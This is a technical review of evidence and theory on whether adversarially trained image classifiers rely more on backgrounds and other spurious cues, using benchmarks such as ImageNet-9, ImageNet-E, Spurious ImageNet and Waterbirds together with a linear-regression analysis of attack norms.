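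This argument assumes that a less accurate model would keep the same ratio of ObjectNet to ImageNet accuracy if it relied on backgrounds no more than before, but there is no particular reason why it should. Suppose every standard model scored 40 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The ratio would then fall from 0.47 for a model with 76% on ImageNet and 36% on ObjectNet to 0.29 for a model with 56% and 16%.

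Research on effective robustness avoids this problem by estimating the expected accuracy from many standard models. Researchers plot each model's accuracy on the new images against its accuracy on ordinary ones and fit a line. A model has effective robustness if its accuracy on the new images is higher than the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. The line need not pass through the origin, so the ratio of the two accuracies can vary.

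Xiao and colleagues fitted lines of this kind for ImageNet-9, and their results suggest that the ratio is not constant when backgrounds change. Of the five ImageNet-trained models in their main comparison, the most accurate scores 12.1 points higher than the least accurate on ImageNet (80.0% against 67.9%) but 21.5 points higher on Mixed-Rand. The ratio of Mixed-Rand accuracy to ImageNet accuracy therefore rises from 0.83 to 0.97. If ObjectNet behaves similarly, a robust model's low ratio could simply reflect its low clean accuracy. But the five models cover a narrow range, and extending their trend to a robust model with 55% accuracy would be risky.

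The models that Moayeri and colleagues tested would allow a fairer comparison, because their robust ResNeXt and DenseNet score 66.3% and 67.0% on ImageNet, close to the 65.3% of their standard MobileNet. If the robust networks still did clearly worse on ObjectNet than standard networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, that would strengthen the case that robust models rely more on spurious cues.

ObjectNet also changes how the objects themselves look. A chair lying on its side, for example, looks different from an upright one against any background. Moayeri and colleagues describe ObjectNet as affecting only spurious features, which seems wrong if the object's appearance counts as a core feature. A robust model might do badly on ObjectNet because it relies on the usual background, or because it recognises only familiar views of the object.

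### Changing one property at a time

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separates these possibilities by changing either the background or the object's size, position or orientation. It used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce 47,872 edited images from 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals. The generated backgrounds blend with the animal better than pasted ones do, and by a standard statistical measure the edited images resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs more closely than ImageNet-9's images do.

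On the original photographs, a standard ResNet-50 scored 92.7% and an adversarially trained one 82.0%. The edits lowered their accuracy by the following amounts:

| Edit | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (image passed through the generator only) | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Random background | 13.3 | 15.3 |
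| Background designed to mislead | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.3 | 25.5 |
| Object shrunk and moved | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| Object rotated | 25.1 | 32.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to all these kinds of change, and that larger ℓ2 budgets make the problem worse. Their background results are more mixed, with the robust model losing about two points more than the standard one on random backgrounds, almost the same on complex backgrounds and less on simple ones.

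The first row serves the same purpose as Mixed-Same in ImageNet-9, because it shows how much accuracy the models lose when the generator makes no deliberate edit. Subtracting that loss from the loss on random backgrounds leaves 11.4 points for the standard model and 14.6 for the robust one, a clearer difference. The robust model still loses less on simple backgrounds. Perhaps simplifying a background mainly removes fine detail, which a robust model may use less.

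Apart from backgrounds designed to mislead, the robust model's largest extra losses came from rotating the object and from shrinking and moving it. Robust models seem to have trouble with unfamiliar views as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. Because unusual views are common in ObjectNet, robust models' poor results on it are weak evidence about backgrounds in particular.

An object's size and position can also change how much a model depends on the surroundings. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) collected outlines of objects from 15 ImageNet classes with especially strong spurious cues. Models relied on such cues far more than they did in RIVAL10, which the researchers attribute partly to the objects being smaller and further from the centre. *Corner Cases* (2025) varies size and position deliberately. For one set of centred objects, halving the object's size from 112 to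 56 pixels lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.4% to 45.8%. The same model may therefore produce very different results on a benchmark with small objects than on one with large objects.

All of these tests use unattacked images, and backgrounds may matter differently under attack. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that replacing the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 images with plain white raised a robust model's accuracy under attack from 26.2% to 40.3%, but hardly changed its predictions on unattacked images. A test on unattacked images alone would have suggested that the background made little difference to this model.

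### Photographs of the spurious cue alone

Both robust and standard models mistake hummingbird feeders for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how badly each model confuses spurious cues like this with the real objects. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, all showing a spurious cue without the object. The score for each class is the chance that a model assigns the class a higher probability for a random photograph of the object than for a random photograph of the cue alone. A score of 1 means the model always ranks the object higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

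Two robust ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651 on average across the classes, compared with 0.851 for a standard ResNet-50. Every other model in the comparison scored at least 0.748. Taken at face value, this is one of the largest differences between robust and standard models in any test of spurious cues.

The researchers chose the photographs in a way that put the first robust model at a disadvantage. They ranked the candidates using its internal features, then kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers, including this model, misclassified. But the second robust model was not used in the selection and scored almost as low, while ConvNeXt-B, a standard network among the four classifiers, scored at least 0.80. Selection bias probably explains some of the difference. The second robust model may share many of the first one's weaknesses, so the selection could have lowered its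 score too.

Differences in clean accuracy again complicate the comparison. The two robust models classify about 57% and 58% of ImageNet test images correctly, while every standard model with a reported accuracy is above 79%. A model that often fails to recognise real hummingbirds will give many of them a low probability, which lowers its score even if it does not mistake feeders for hummingbirds unusually often.

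Neuhaus and colleagues then removed the identified spurious features' contribution to each model's class scores. This raised the robust models' scores to about 0.76 and lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The standard ResNet-50 improved only from 0.851 to 0.860. The researchers had identified the features using a robust model, so the method may simply fit robust models better. Still, the large improvement suggests that much of the robust models' original low score came from specific spurious cues and not just from failing to recognise the real objects.

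### Transformers and CLIP

Almost all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks released by 2022. Li and colleagues also compared standard and adversarially trained versions of several architectures, but they tested changes in object size. A search of arXiv found no study that measured reliance on backgrounds in adversarially trained transformers. Such models exist, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses two, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-L with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, to study whether robust models categorise images as people do.

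Researchers still use ImageNet-9 to test newer models. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies it to 24 off-the-shelf classifiers, including several kinds of transformer. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that transformers with advanced pre-training, such as DINOv2, had larger background gaps than ordinary convolutional networks. The paper's proposed model, which finds the object and masks out everything else, had a gap of only 2.4 points.

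Models trained on captioned images can also depend heavily on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) presents one that scored 91.0% on Mixed-Same and 79.8% on Mixed-Rand. A fine-tuned version of CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, lost 18.2 points on ImageNet-E's random backgrounds. It lost more than the robust ResNet-50 did, although it scored 93.7% on the original photographs. It is unclear whether adversarial training would increase or reduce CLIP's dependence on backgrounds.

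## Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and similar benchmarks

ImageNet-9 tests models trained on ordinary photographs, where nobody controlled how often each kind of object appeared against each background. Group-shift benchmarks control this so that their training images contain a known spurious correlation, and researchers measure accuracy separately on test images that follow the correlation and those that break it. Moayeri and colleagues tested their robust models on Waterbirds, the best-known of these benchmarks, and again found that most lost more accuracy than standard models when the background was misleading. But they reported this drop rather than worst-group accuracy, which most other work on Waterbirds uses, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

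### The groups in Waterbirds and CelebA

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

The group sizes come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), except those for landbirds in the test set. These are calculated using the total of 5,794 test images in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), since each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

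A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but get every bird in the two minority groups wrong. On the test set, it would score 50%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds therefore depends heavily on how researchers weight the groups. Many follow Sagawa and colleagues and weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the average. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a weighted average of 98.1% for a standard ResNet-50 whose worst-group accuracy is 74.9%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) does not use these weights. Its standard ResNet-50 has the same worst-group accuracy but an average of 93.6%.

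CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the other common benchmark. The model must classify whether a person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Gender predicts hair color much better for men than for women, since 98% of the men are not blond, compared with 76% of the women. A model can therefore do well on men by always predicting "not blond". The test set has just 180 blond men, so when accuracy on this group is near 50%, the sampling error is about four points.

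### Robust features on Waterbirds

As in the RIVAL10 tests, Moayeri and colleagues trained a new linear final layer for each of their twenty robust ResNets and the two standard ones, this time on the Waterbirds training set. They froze the other weights so that the robust networks would stay resistant to attack. Training lasted ten passes through the data according to the main text and fifteen according to the appendix. They kept the version with the highest validation accuracy from each run.

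The group gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on the majority groups and its accuracy on the minority groups. This gap was larger than the standard model's for all ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks and for six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and it grew almost steadily with the attack budget. Wide ResNet-50 and five other architectures gave broadly similar results.

Six out of ten is close to what chance would produce, so the ℓ∞ count is weak evidence by itself, and the trend with budget is better evidence. As on ImageNet-9, lower clean accuracy could explain some of that trend, but it does not easily explain the difference between the two norms.

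The validation set has as many birds of each class on land as on water, so choosing the version with the highest validation accuracy favors versions that depend less on the background. Both robust and standard models had this advantage, and the gaps might have been larger without it.

### Group gap and worst-group accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues plot majority and minority accuracy without separating landbirds from waterbirds. Their minority accuracy therefore mostly reflects landbirds on water, which make up 78% of the minority test images. Waterbirds on land, usually the worst group for standard models, make up the other 22%, so if accuracy on them fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, minority accuracy would fall by about 4.

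A model that labels every bird a landbird scores 78% on both the majority and the minority images, so its group gap is zero. Its worst-group accuracy is also zero, because it misclassifies every waterbird.

Less extreme models can also rank differently on the two measures. The three below are invented, but the pooled figures use the real sizes of the test groups:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
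|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 80% | 85% | 76% |
| Waterbird on land | 65% | 50% | 70% |
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 82% | 98% |
| Majority accuracy | 98.1% | 92.1% | 98.8% |
| Minority accuracy | 76.7% | 77.2% | 74.7% |
| Group gap | 21.4 points | 14.9 points | 24.1 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 65% | 50% | 70% |
| Average minus worst-group accuracy | 22.4 points | 34.7 points | 16.7 points |

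Suppose Model A is the standard model. Compared with Model A, Model B has a smaller group gap and slightly higher minority accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 15 points lower because it predicts "landbird" more often. Model C has a larger group gap and higher worst-group accuracy than Model A. The last row shows a different gap, which *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses to measure reliance on spurious correlations. Ranking the three models by this gap gives the opposite order to ranking them by the group gap.

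The larger group gaps of robust models could therefore come with either lower or higher worst-group accuracy. Lower seems more likely because robust features generally carry less detail about the bird, but confirming this would require accuracy figures for all four groups.

Even a fall in worst-group accuracy might have little to do with backgrounds, because adversarial training often leaves a model much worse at some classes than at others. In *WAT* (2023), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, classified 46% of attacked images correctly on average but only 23% in its worst class. If a robust model were simply bad at recognising waterbirds, its accuracy on them would fall against both water and land backgrounds, which would also be visible in the figures for the four groups.

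### What a new final layer can show

If the frozen features describe the bird poorly, the new layer will give more weight to the background, which matches the label in 95% of the training images. A larger group gap could therefore mean that adversarial training weakened the network's bird features, that it made background features easier to use, or both. Differences in feature scale could also affect the gap, because the same number of training passes might bring one layer closer to its best weights than another.

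Moayeri and colleagues measured how well features learned under attack on ImageNet work for a different task, so their experiment does not show what adversarial training on Waterbirds itself would produce. The frozen part of each network learned only from ImageNet, while the new layer learned from Waterbirds without any attacks. In adversarial training on Waterbirds, the whole network could adapt to telling these birds apart under attack, and it might rely on the background more or less than the frozen networks did.

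The standard models in this experiment also differ from the usual Waterbirds baselines. Most researchers start from ImageNet weights and then train the entire network on Waterbirds, so its features can adapt to the birds. Published figures for standard training are therefore not a fair comparison for the frozen robust models.

### Last-layer retraining

Poor accuracy on minority groups does not mean that a network has failed to learn about the object. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and on a version with plain grey backgrounds. They then tested each model on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds against grey:

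| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The strength of the correlation greatly affected accuracy on ordinary images but had almost no effect on images with the background greyed out. Even the model that had never seen a bird on the wrong background could recognise the birds once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that standard networks learn the core features nearly as well as they would without the correlation, but that the final layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

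The last row of the table makes it harder to use worst-group accuracy to measure reliance on spurious correlations. A model trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, yet it did hardly better on ordinary images than the model trained with a 95% correlation. It may have learned something about backgrounds from ImageNet pretraining, or the unfamiliar scenery may have disrupted its predictions. Roder and Schweighofer found something similar for models that had not been trained on Waterbirds. CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, and Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background.

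Kirichenko and colleagues used their finding to build a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR), or last-layer retraining:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the full, unbalanced training set.
2. Discard its final layer and freeze everything else.
3. Train a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group. For Waterbirds, this means 133 validation images per group, because the smallest groups have no more.

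They repeated the last step with ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights. They also added a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Weighted average accuracy fell by about four points on each, because the background and the person's gender help classify the majority groups.

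Retraining cannot recover information that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues made images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, where the photograph determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, they could not predict the vehicle from the network's features with high accuracy, but they could when it matched in 99% of them.

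Retraining the last layer on balanced data would be a useful test of robust models. Moayeri and colleagues trained their final layers on the unbalanced Waterbirds data, which encourages a layer to use the background even if the bird features are excellent. Balanced data would remove that incentive. If robust and standard features then gave similar worst-group accuracy, the larger gaps would mostly come from how the final layer weighted the features. If robust features still did worse, adversarial training probably removed information about the birds.

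Existing evidence does not settle which is more likely. The RIVAL10 tests with grey backgrounds suggested that the features of both standard and robust ResNets were inadequate. But Kirichenko and colleagues froze a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 and trained a new layer on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs. The resulting model was 92% accurate on objects against black backgrounds and 86% accurate on objects against random ones. They did not test robust networks.

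### Adversarial training on other shifted data

Worst-group accuracy figures on Waterbirds, CelebA or MetaShift are hard to find for adversarially trained or robustly pretrained models, although some may exist. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trains Waterbirds models on adversarial perturbations, but with altered labels, which differs from adversarial training.

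The closest evidence comes from Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They distinguish two ways in which test images can differ from training images. In a correlation shift, the same spurious features appear in both but go with different labels. In a diversity shift, the test images have features that were absent from training, as when a model trained on cartoons has to classify sketches. They compared standard training, ordinary adversarial training and their own variant on two datasets of each kind:

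| Training method | Coloured digits (correlation) | NICO (correlation) | PACS (diversity) | Terra Incognita (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Domain-wise adversarial | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

The spurious feature is colour in the digits and context, such as grass, in NICO. Ordinary adversarial training did slightly worse than standard training on both, but on NICO the standard deviation for standard training was as large as the difference. Xin and colleagues also took the standard-training figures from earlier papers instead of running both methods themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence that adversarial training harms accuracy under correlation shift, and they show no benefit. The figures are accuracies over whole test sets, so they could hide larger changes in particular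 groups.

The domain-wise variant applies a single perturbation to all the training images from one environment. Xin and colleagues reason that a shared perturbation cannot fit the shape of each cat in the "on grass" images, so it mostly disrupts the grass that the images share. The model then learns to rely less on the grass. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs each image separately and may damage the cat instead.

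This variant gained ten points on the digits but only half a point on NICO, well within the variation between runs. Xin and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet-9's Mixed-Same images and tested them on Mixed-Rand, where the variant scored 72.6% and standard training 71.9%. The size of the perturbation mattered more. On NICO, accuracy reached 72.6% with ℓ2 budgets between 0.01 and 0.1 but did not exceed 67.9% with budgets between 1 and 10. The method also requires a label for each training image's environment. A single perturbation for the entire training set, which requires no such labels, gave 58.7% on the digits and 69.1% on NICO.

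Medical images would be an important test, since networks trained to detect pneumonia have relied on metal markers specific to each hospital. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) applied adversarial training to nearly 200,000 chest X-rays and to knee and lung scans. Robust models performed worse than standard ones, though the difference was smaller with enough training data. The paper measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. This can be high across all patients even if the model depends on a hospital's markers. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which studies group shifts, also uses this measure for skin photographs, although it reports worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds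 and CelebA.

### Standard training and group-aware methods

Group-aware methods use information about which images belong to which group. Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gives more weight during training to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add a penalty, called SCER, when the final layer relies on differences between images of the same class on different backgrounds. They compare worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of photographs in which the context is the spurious attribute:

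| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
| PDE (adds training data in stages) | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| ElRep (penalises large feature values) | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% |

The best methods gain more than 20 points on Waterbirds and CelebA but only about four on MetaShift, where two of them do worse than standard training. A robust model's results on one benchmark therefore might not carry over to another.

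Results for the same method also differ a lot between papers. For standard training on Waterbirds, they range from 57.3% (Kumar) to 74.9% (Kirichenko and colleagues). Group DRO scored 78.6% in *Change is Hard* (2023), from which Park and colleagues took their figure, 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison and 91.4% in *Just Train Twice* (2021). The Just Train Twice method, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, scored 86.7% in one comparison and 72.0% in another. Part of the variation probably comes from how researchers choose when to stop training. Roder and Schweighofer used average validation accuracy, while many others use group labels.

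Techniques that have nothing to do with groups can also affect worst-group accuracy. In *Change is Hard*, mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, reached 78.2%, almost the same as Group DRO. Roder and Schweighofer combined mixup with other alterations and found no improvement over standard training. A change of five or ten points from adversarial training would be weak evidence about spurious cues unless the same researchers had trained and tuned a standard model in the same way.

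In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe retraining the last layer on frozen standard features as the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness. Other recent methods change the image backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to make four versions of each training image with random backgrounds, and raises worst-group accuracy by 12 to 22 points on its three benchmarks.

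Roder and Schweighofer's method cuts out the birds and pastes them onto other backgrounds from the training set. They also tested it with both minority groups removed from the training data, so that the background always matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy was then 92.2% with their method, 33.4% with standard training, and 15.1% with last-layer retraining, which had no images that broke the correlation.

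## Why theory predicts more reliance under some attack norms than others

On ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, training against ℓ2 attacks increased reliance on backgrounds more consistently than training against ℓ∞ attacks did. Moayeri and colleagues explain this with a linear regression model, in which defending against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks makes a model use spurious features, while defending against ℓ∞ attacks does so only if the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core ones. Wang and colleagues analyse a classification model and find that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Much of the disagreement arises because standard training already leads to some use of spurious features in the classification model, but to none in the regression model.

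### How an attack becomes a penalty on the weights

The regression model predicts a number Y from a list of features X:

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

Here θ* is the list of true weights, ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the sum of each feature times its weight, and W is random noise. The true weight of every spurious feature is zero. The features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so a spurious feature can correlate with the core features, but it adds no information about Y beyond what the core features provide.

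A linear model with weights θ predicts ⟨X, θ⟩ and makes an error r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the features changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. With a budget of ε in the ℓp norm, the largest possible change is ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual norm depends on the attacker's best strategy:

- An ℓ1 attacker spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.
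- An ℓ2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the dual norm is again the ℓ2 norm.
- An ℓ∞ attacker changes every feature by the full ε, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

The attacker can always choose the sign of the change so that it adds to the existing error. The worst-case squared error is therefore (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)². To average this over all inputs, Moayeri and colleagues use the fact that r is Gaussian with mean zero. Its variance is σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and σ_w² is the variance of the noise. The average of |r| is then c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Expanding the square and averaging each term gives the adversarial loss:

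σ² + 2c₁εσ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q² = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where c₂ = 1 − c₁², or about 0.36. The loss depends on the weights in only two ways, through the ordinary error σ and through the size of the weights ‖θ‖_q. Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The loss is also convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

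Statisticians have used penalties like these for decades. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all of them. The Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) show in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that ℓ2 adversarial training closely resembles ridge regression and ℓ∞ adversarial training closely resembles the Lasso. They fitted all four methods to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As the budget grew, the weights under ℓ∞ training changed almost exactly as the Lasso's did.

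### A worked example with two features

A small example, invented for illustration, makes the effect on spurious features easier to see. It has one core feature and one spurious feature, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of ρ between them. Y equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true weights are 1 and 0. If the model gives the core feature a weight of a and the spurious feature a weight of b, its squared error without an attack is

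σ² = (1 − a)² − 2ρ(1 − a)b + b² + 0.01

Without a penalty, the best weights are a = 1 and b = 0. A penalty pulls a below 1, so the prediction misses part of the core feature's effect. The spurious feature correlates with that missing part and can partly replace it. In the formula, a positive b lowers the error through the middle term only if a is less than 1.

Under ℓ2 attacks, the best weights are those of ridge regression, which minimises σ² + λ(a² + b²) for some strength λ that depends on the budget. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

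a = (1 + λ − ρ²) / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

b = ρλ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

The table below shows the results for ρ = 0.5. Its last column is Moayeri and colleagues' measure of reliance, the squared weight on spurious features as a share of the total squared weight.

| Ridge strength λ | Equivalent ℓ2 budget | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
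| 1 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 17.8% |
| No upper limit | Approaches 1.39 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 20% |

A budget of 1 is a strong attack, since it can shift a feature by a whole standard deviation. Budgets up to about 0.5 barely change the spurious share. Above 1.39, the best response is to set both weights to zero and ignore the input. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that any finite dataset has a budget above which the best weights are exactly zero, whereas ridge regression's weights only approach zero as its penalty grows.

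As the strength increases, the spurious share keeps rising, but the spurious weight peaks and then falls. If the correlation disappears in new data, the squared error grows by 2ρ(1 − a)b, which is 0.07 at a strength of 1 and 0.04 at a strength of 10. The error grows less at a strength of 10, even though the spurious share is larger, because the model barely responds to either feature. Absolute and relative background gaps can rank image models differently for a similar reason.

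This result depends on the features being correlated. Moayeri and colleagues build on *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020), where the features are uncorrelated. In that setting, with unlimited data, defending against an ℓ2 attack divides every true weight by the same number, so a feature with a true weight of zero stays at zero.

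### The same example under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty depends on |a| + |b|, so adding a unit of weight to either feature raises the penalty equally, and the model should put the weight where it reduces the error most. Starting from b = 0, extra weight reduces the squared error at a rate of 2(1 − a) on the core feature and 2ρ(1 − a) on the spurious feature. As long as ρ is below 1, the core feature is the better choice, and the spurious weight stays at exactly zero for any attack budget.

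This changes if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. Multiplying the feature by s makes each unit of its weight s times as effective, so the rate becomes 2ρs(1 − a). The model starts to use the spurious feature only when s exceeds 1/ρ. When ρ = 0.5, the feature's scale must be more than twice that of the core feature.

At a large enough scale, ℓ∞ training can have a more extreme effect than ℓ2 training does in the equal-scale example. With a scale of 3, the core weight reaches zero at a budget of about 1.18, and from there up to about 1.87 the model predicts from the spurious feature alone. The spurious share also understates reliance here, because each unit of weight on the stretched feature changes the prediction three times as much.

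Under ℓ1 attacks, only the larger of the two weights is penalised. While the core weight a is larger, the spurious weight takes the value that minimises the error, ρ(1 − a), which is above zero once a falls below 1. The two weights meet at 1/3 when the attack budget reaches about 0.92, then shrink together as the budget grows.

| Attack norm | Size of the weights as the penalty measures it | When the model starts to use the spurious feature | Spurious share at large budgets, equal scales |
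|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest absolute weight | At any budget above zero | 50% |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squares | At any budget above zero | Approaches 20% |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of absolute weights | Only if its scale is more than twice the core feature's | 0% |

The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 and budgets small enough that some weight remains.

### Spreading the attacker's budget

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between norms as a game. If a model uses only core features, an attacker needs to perturb only those. The spurious features are normally worse for prediction, but they now have the advantage of being unperturbed. If the model used only spurious features, the attacker would perturb those instead, and the core features would become more useful again. In equilibrium, the model uses both, and it relies more on the spurious features as the attacker's budget increases.

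Suppose a model can either give one feature a weight of 1 or give two features a weight of 0.5 each. With one feature, an attacker with budget ε can change the prediction by ε under the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. Splitting the weight reduces the change to 0.5ε under ℓ1 and about 0.71ε under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, so the prediction can still change by ε.

Scale matters under ℓ∞ because the budget limits the change in a feature's raw value. If a feature ranges over hundreds of units, a change of one unit hardly affects it. A spurious feature on a large enough scale is therefore reliable under attack, even though the attacker can perturb it without reducing the budget for other features.

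Moayeri and colleagues state more simply that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only when their scale is larger than that of the core features. This holds in the two-feature example but not in general. Suppose Y is the sum of two uncorrelated core features plus noise, a spurious feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each core feature, and all three features have variance 1. When the penalty shrinks both core weights equally, adding weight to the spurious feature partly makes up for both. This reduces the error 1.2 times as fast as adding the same weight to either core feature, so the model uses the spurious feature even though all the scales are equal.

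This exception could matter for photographs. A lake predicts many of a waterbird's features, including its bill, feet and plumage. The lake might therefore be useful to a model under ℓ∞ attack at a smaller scale than the two-feature example suggests.

### Five-feature simulations

The formula for the adversarial loss applies to any of these norms, but it does not by itself show how reliance changes with the budget, so Moayeri and colleagues used simulations. Their data have two core features and three spurious ones, all with variance 1, and a parameter η controls the correlation between the two kinds. They found the weights that minimise the adversarial loss for various budgets, norms and values of η, then calculated the spurious share.

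Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share rose with the budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model did not use the spurious features until the researchers multiplied them by a scaling factor. The share then rose with both the factor and the budget.

The number of features also affected the spurious share. Under ℓ1 attacks with large budgets, the share levelled off at (m − c)/m, the fraction of features that are spurious, where m is the total number of features and c the number of core ones. With three spurious features out of five, that is 60%. The share levelled off there because the ℓ1 attacker's penalty depends only on the largest weight, which encourages the model to weight every feature equally. Under ℓ2 attacks, adding more spurious features also increased the share. A model trained against these attacks might therefore depend more on a background with many separate cues than on a background with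 one.

Another simulation tested what happens when the correlations change. The researchers adversarially trained one model on all five features and another on only the core features. To change the correlations, they added random noise to the parameters used to generate the spurious features. The model trained on all five features was consistently more vulnerable to this shift. Without the shift, which model had the lower error depended on the settings.

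The result is less informative than it may seem. The noise leaves the core features unchanged, so it cannot affect a model given only those features. It also increases the average variance of the spurious features and disrupts their correlations, which would hurt any model that gives them weight. Both models were trained adversarially, so the simulation measures how much using spurious features hurts performance, not how adversarial training differs from standard training.

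The ℓ∞ version used η = 0.25 and multiplied the spurious features by 3. By the same reasoning as in the two-feature example, the threshold for these data is about 2.85. A scale of 3 is only just above it, so the simulation shows what can happen once a feature passes the threshold, but at a scale just below the threshold the model would not have relied on the spurious features at all.

### What the regression model leaves out

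Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. Their model assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This roughly fits an animal and its background, but not a cue such as the overall colour of an image, which also changes the object's pixels. They also analyse the average loss over the whole distribution, which in effect assumes unlimited training data. They say results for finite datasets are difficult to derive even for ℓ2 attacks.

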